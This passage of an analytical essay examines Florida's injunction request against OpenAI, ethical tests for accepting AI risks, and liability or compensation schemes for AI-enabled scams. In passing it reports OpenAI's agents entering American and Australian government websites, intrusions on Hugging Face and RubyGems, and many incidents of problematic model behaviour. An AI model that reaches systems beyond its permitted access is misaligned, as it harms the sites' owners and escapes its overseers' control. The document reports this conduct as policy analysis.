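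The two sides spent the summer disputing which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to a federal court in Fort Pierce, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported in July. By 10 September a federal judge had sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

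On 28 September, six days before Politico published its interview, Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what he wants the court to do:

- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails;
- bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT;
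- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, and from misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
- restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

The first request is the most relevant to Altman's line. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the state's wording, "third-party approved safety guardrails". The power to approve guardrails is stronger than the powers OpenAI gave the four groups of outside assessors in November, who can publish what they find but cannot forbid anything.

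Florida's lawyers cited the Hugging Face intrusion, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, and the agents' visits to American and Australian government sites. They also relied on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by models. Walker and Lotz (2026) add in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that investigators knew of no real-world harm from most of the cases they had examined. The incident count is better evidence that models often misbehave than that they have injured people in Florida.

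The lawyers also argued that OpenAI had publicly endorsed the order they were seeking. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the lawyers wrote, according to Stan. That overstates what Altman had said. He had supported slower progress and outside evaluators, but neither commits him to letting a Florida judge supervise his research. OpenAI had just paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards, so the injunction might have changed little at first, but OpenAI would have lost the power to decide when to resume.

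Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a good objection, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave Anthropic, Google and every other developer free to continue, and might shift customers to a company with weaker safeguards.

The request is also a poor match for the lawsuit. Before granting a temporary injunction, a Florida court normally considers whether the party asking for it is likely to win, whether that party faces irreparable harm that other remedies could not fix, and whether the order would serve the public interest. A consumer protection case suits complaints about children's data or misleading safety claims, but it is harder to show that OpenAI has deceived consumers with a model it has not finished training.

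To consider the public interest, the judge would have to weigh AI's benefits against its harms, much as Altman did, but with evidence from both sides and the possibility of an appeal. The judge, who sits in a county of about 100,000 residents, would also be deciding for people worldwide. Anyone who agrees with DeSantis that a few executives should not choose for everyone might also doubt that one judge should. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, lists the motion as "under deliberation".

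### Consent

People who sign up for ChatGPT agree to OpenAI's terms and can leave when they like. But a scammer can also use a copy of a woman's voice to call her retired father, who has never used a chatbot. He never agreed to that risk and cannot opt out of the calls. Altman was only making a recommendation, but OpenAI releases its models without waiting to find out whether the public accepts it.

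But asking for everyone's individual consent would be unreasonable. Every car puts pedestrians at slight risk, and if each pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. Even medicines affect people who don't take them. A drug that makes a driver drowsy endangers other road users, and heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that can infect anyone.

Altman can fairly appeal to examples like cars and medicines, but these come with rules that AI mostly lacks. Drivers must pass a test, manufacturers must meet safety standards, and most countries require insurance that pays people injured by drivers. Drug companies must show trial evidence before selling a new medicine. Voters did not approve each of these risks, but they can replace the politicians who set the rules. Developers of frontier models still set most of the rules themselves. The comparison therefore supports Amodei's regulator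 at least as well as it supports Altman's lighter approach.

Altman told David Senra in August that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", and he does not argue that executives should decide everything. SiliconANGLE took the remark to mean that social choices should steer AI. In the same interview he called public scepticism of rapid change "probably a good feature of human society", according to Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026). He also said the industry had explained AI's benefits badly.

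Better explanations might persuade more people to accept the bargain, but persuading people is different from letting them decide. Altman talks about agency in terms of what people can do as users, such as starting a business with AI's help. Users can choose what to ask a chatbot or switch to another one, but they can't individually choose how many AI-written scams circulate in their country. People can control shared harms like these only together, through governments and courts.

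### Whether the winners could pay

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge policies that help some people and hurt others. In Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

On the available figures, ordinary AI fraud in the United States easily passes this test. The AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025 come to about $11 per regular user of generative AI, while those users valued a year of access at nearly $1,200.

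The test's weakness is that the winners don't have to compensate the losers. Suppose a chatbot saves a million office workers $10 each and helps a thief steal $50,000 from one widow. The workers gain $10 million in total, enough to refund her 200 times over, so the policy passes even if she gets nothing back.

The test can also favour the rich, because the amount people would pay for something depends on how much they have. A wealthy user might pay $500 a year to avoid writing routine emails, which would count for more than a poor family's loss of $400 in rent money. And no payment is enough for some losses. When someone dies, a court can award money to the family but cannot compensate the victim.

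Money could put right the harm from many scams and hacks, but after a large enough catastrophe, such as human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. This gives Altman's distinction some support. But anyone who defends tolerating harms on these grounds should want someone to compensate the victims.

### Whether the people at risk benefit

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sets a stricter standard in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He begins by presuming that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. Applied strictly, this right would forbid driving and much else, so he allows exposing someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

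Two drivers endanger each other, for example, but each also gains from being allowed to drive. A factory that poisons one village to make cheap goods for a city fails the test, however many people in the city benefit. Altman's claim that good uses far outweigh bad ones is about the total, so it cannot by itself show that the arrangement is good for the retired man.

It may be, since AI could help his doctor catch an illness early or help his bank block a suspicious payment. Broad access is Altman's best reply to Hansson, because anyone with a phone can use a free chatbot and get some of the benefit directly. But ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are about 15 per cent of the world's population. Many of the others use a competing product or benefit indirectly, and some face the scams while getting very little in return.

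Fairness also depends on whether victims are compensated. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. American law gives much weaker protection to customers who authorised the payment themselves. An American tricked by an AI-written message could therefore lose retirement savings that a British bank might have refunded within days.

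The two standards can give different answers:

| Case | Could the winners compensate the losers? | Does a fair system work to the victim's advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| A scammer deceives a British ChatGPT user, whose bank refunds the money | Yes | Probably |
| A scammer empties the savings of an American who gets little from AI and no refund | Yes, though nobody has to | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents enter an Australian government website | Probably, if the damage stays small | Doubtful, since the Australian government heard about it only months later |
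| An AI system kills most of humanity | No | No |

Both standards support Altman's refusal to accept catastrophe. They differ over the uncompensated American, one of the victims Altman asks the world to accept. Refunding the American would bring that case much closer to the British one without restricting anyone's access to AI.

Hansson's test is demanding, and a defender of Altman could say that few technologies would pass it for every person. Some people live under a flight path and gain almost nothing from aviation, for example. But governments often respond by limiting night flights or paying for soundproofing. The test can be useful even if nothing passes it perfectly, because it identifies the people to whom a society owes something more.

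### The judge's own interest

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman said he owned no shares in OpenAI, so the word "rich" in Marcus's complaint may have described the company's investors better than Altman at the time. "Powerful" is harder to dispute, since Altman's influence depends on OpenAI's success.

Altman's interest matters little for claims anyone can examine, such as his claim that preventing all misuse would mean severe limits on access. It matters more when outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgment, for example that the remaining risk from a model is acceptable.

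A company's judgement could differ from the public's even if the company is honest. Suppose a new model would bring society $100 million in benefits, of which OpenAI would keep $20 million. Society gains from the release as long as the expected harm is below $100 million. But if OpenAI has to pay for only 5 per cent of the harm, it profits until the expected harm reaches $400 million.

If OpenAI had to pay for all of the harm, it would withhold the model once the expected harm passed $20 million, and society would lose some releases that were worth having. The company's interests match society's when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit, in this case 20 per cent. Altman could therefore reasonably resist unlimited liability while accepting much more liability than a company bears when its victims cannot sue.

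Altman has sometimes acted against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest, most clearly when he halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. This is some evidence of good faith, but the public cannot rely on every future chief executive to do the same. His critics also have interests. DeSantis appointed Uthmeier, his former chief of staff, as attorney general, and politicians can win votes by attacking unpopular companies. OpenAI's competitors would gain from an order that stopped only OpenAI. Since nobody involved is fully impartial, it helps to have one body make the decision, another check the evidence, and both explain themselves in public.

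### Which risks people accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with estimates of what people gained from different activities. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them. Starr inferred this from what people did, so his figure may partly reflect poor information or a lack of alternatives.

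In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. Participants would tolerate more risk from those with larger benefits, but were stricter about risks that were involuntary, unfamiliar or potentially catastrophic. They were a small group from Oregon, mostly members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, but later research has often found a similar pattern.

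These results partly fit Altman's line. People seem to treat familiar, limited dangers more leniently than unknown or catastrophic ones, as his words "bounded" and "understand" suggest they should. But someone who receives a scam call has not chosen the risk, and AI is new, so the public is likely to be stricter about AI scams than their average cost would imply.

Recent surveys suggest most Americans do not yet think the bargain favours them. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 24 per cent of US adults expected AI to benefit them personally, while 43 per cent expected it to harm them. Among AI experts, 76 per cent expected to benefit. People can be wrong about what will happen to them, and Pew carried out the survey in 2024, when the models were far weaker. Still, the gap is a good reason not to let experts answer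 Hansson's question on everyone else's behalf.

A Gallup survey from the spring of 2025 came closer to the trade-off Altman described. Eighty per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. But Altman was talking about giving up access to AI for the sake of safety, and someone who wants slower development could still object to losing the AI tools they already use.

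Altman spoke of what "the world" should accept, but opinions about AI vary widely between countries. In another Pew study from 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Americans might therefore reject harms that South Koreans would accept. Researchers could better measure what people would accept by describing particular harms and who would bear them, then asking what people would give up to prevent them.

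### From a remark to a public decision

Courts are already considering who should pay when criminals use chatbots. Three lawsuits concern the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in one, a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss all three. It argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

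The first part of that argument has some force. Few people would want a library to pay for a crime because the criminal had read its books. But unlike a book, a chatbot can respond to a person's stated plans, so a court could reasonably hold its developer to a higher standard. If judges accepted OpenAI's argument in full, many victims of misuse could recover money only from the criminals, who are often impossible to find or unable to pay. That would greatly weaken Thierer's case for letting innovators go first, which relies on courts to correct mistakes afterwards.

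*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains that the threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to be careful if the damage could exceed everything it owns, or if victims cannot show who caused their loss. An AI catastrophe would cause more damage than the developer could pay for, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Scam victims often cannot show who caused their loss, because they rarely know which model, if any, wrote the message. Lawsuits work better when there is a record of what the model did and the developer can afford to pay.

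For scams, a compensation fund might work better. The United States has one for the rare injuries that vaccines cause. It is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, and injured people do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. An annual charge of $11 per AI user could in theory raise enough to refund all the AI-related losses that Americans reported in 2025, before administrative costs. Such a fund would also make the payment that Kaldor only imagined.

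Such a fund would be hard to run. Officials would have to decide which scams involved AI, reject false claims, and avoid making people or banks careless. A flat charge would also give developers no new reason to stop scammers. Charging a company more if investigators repeatedly traced fraud to its models would help, although it might discourage the company from reporting what it found. Extending refunds to all bank transfer fraud, as Britain has largely done, would remove the need to decide whether AI was involved.

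Only a legislature could settle all of these questions together. To turn Altman's recommendation into a public decision, it would have to specify which harms companies may risk, which precautions they must take, who compensates victims, and when lawmakers will review the rules. The FRONTIER Act would settle some of these questions for catastrophic risks. Even if Congress passed it, there would still have been no vote on the scams and smaller hacks that Altman asked the world to accept.

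Most of the people affected would also have no say in an American law. Other countries can set conditions for AI products sold to their citizens, but they have less power over what happens during a test in California. Australia's parliament could question an OpenAI executive about the agents only after they had entered its government's websites.
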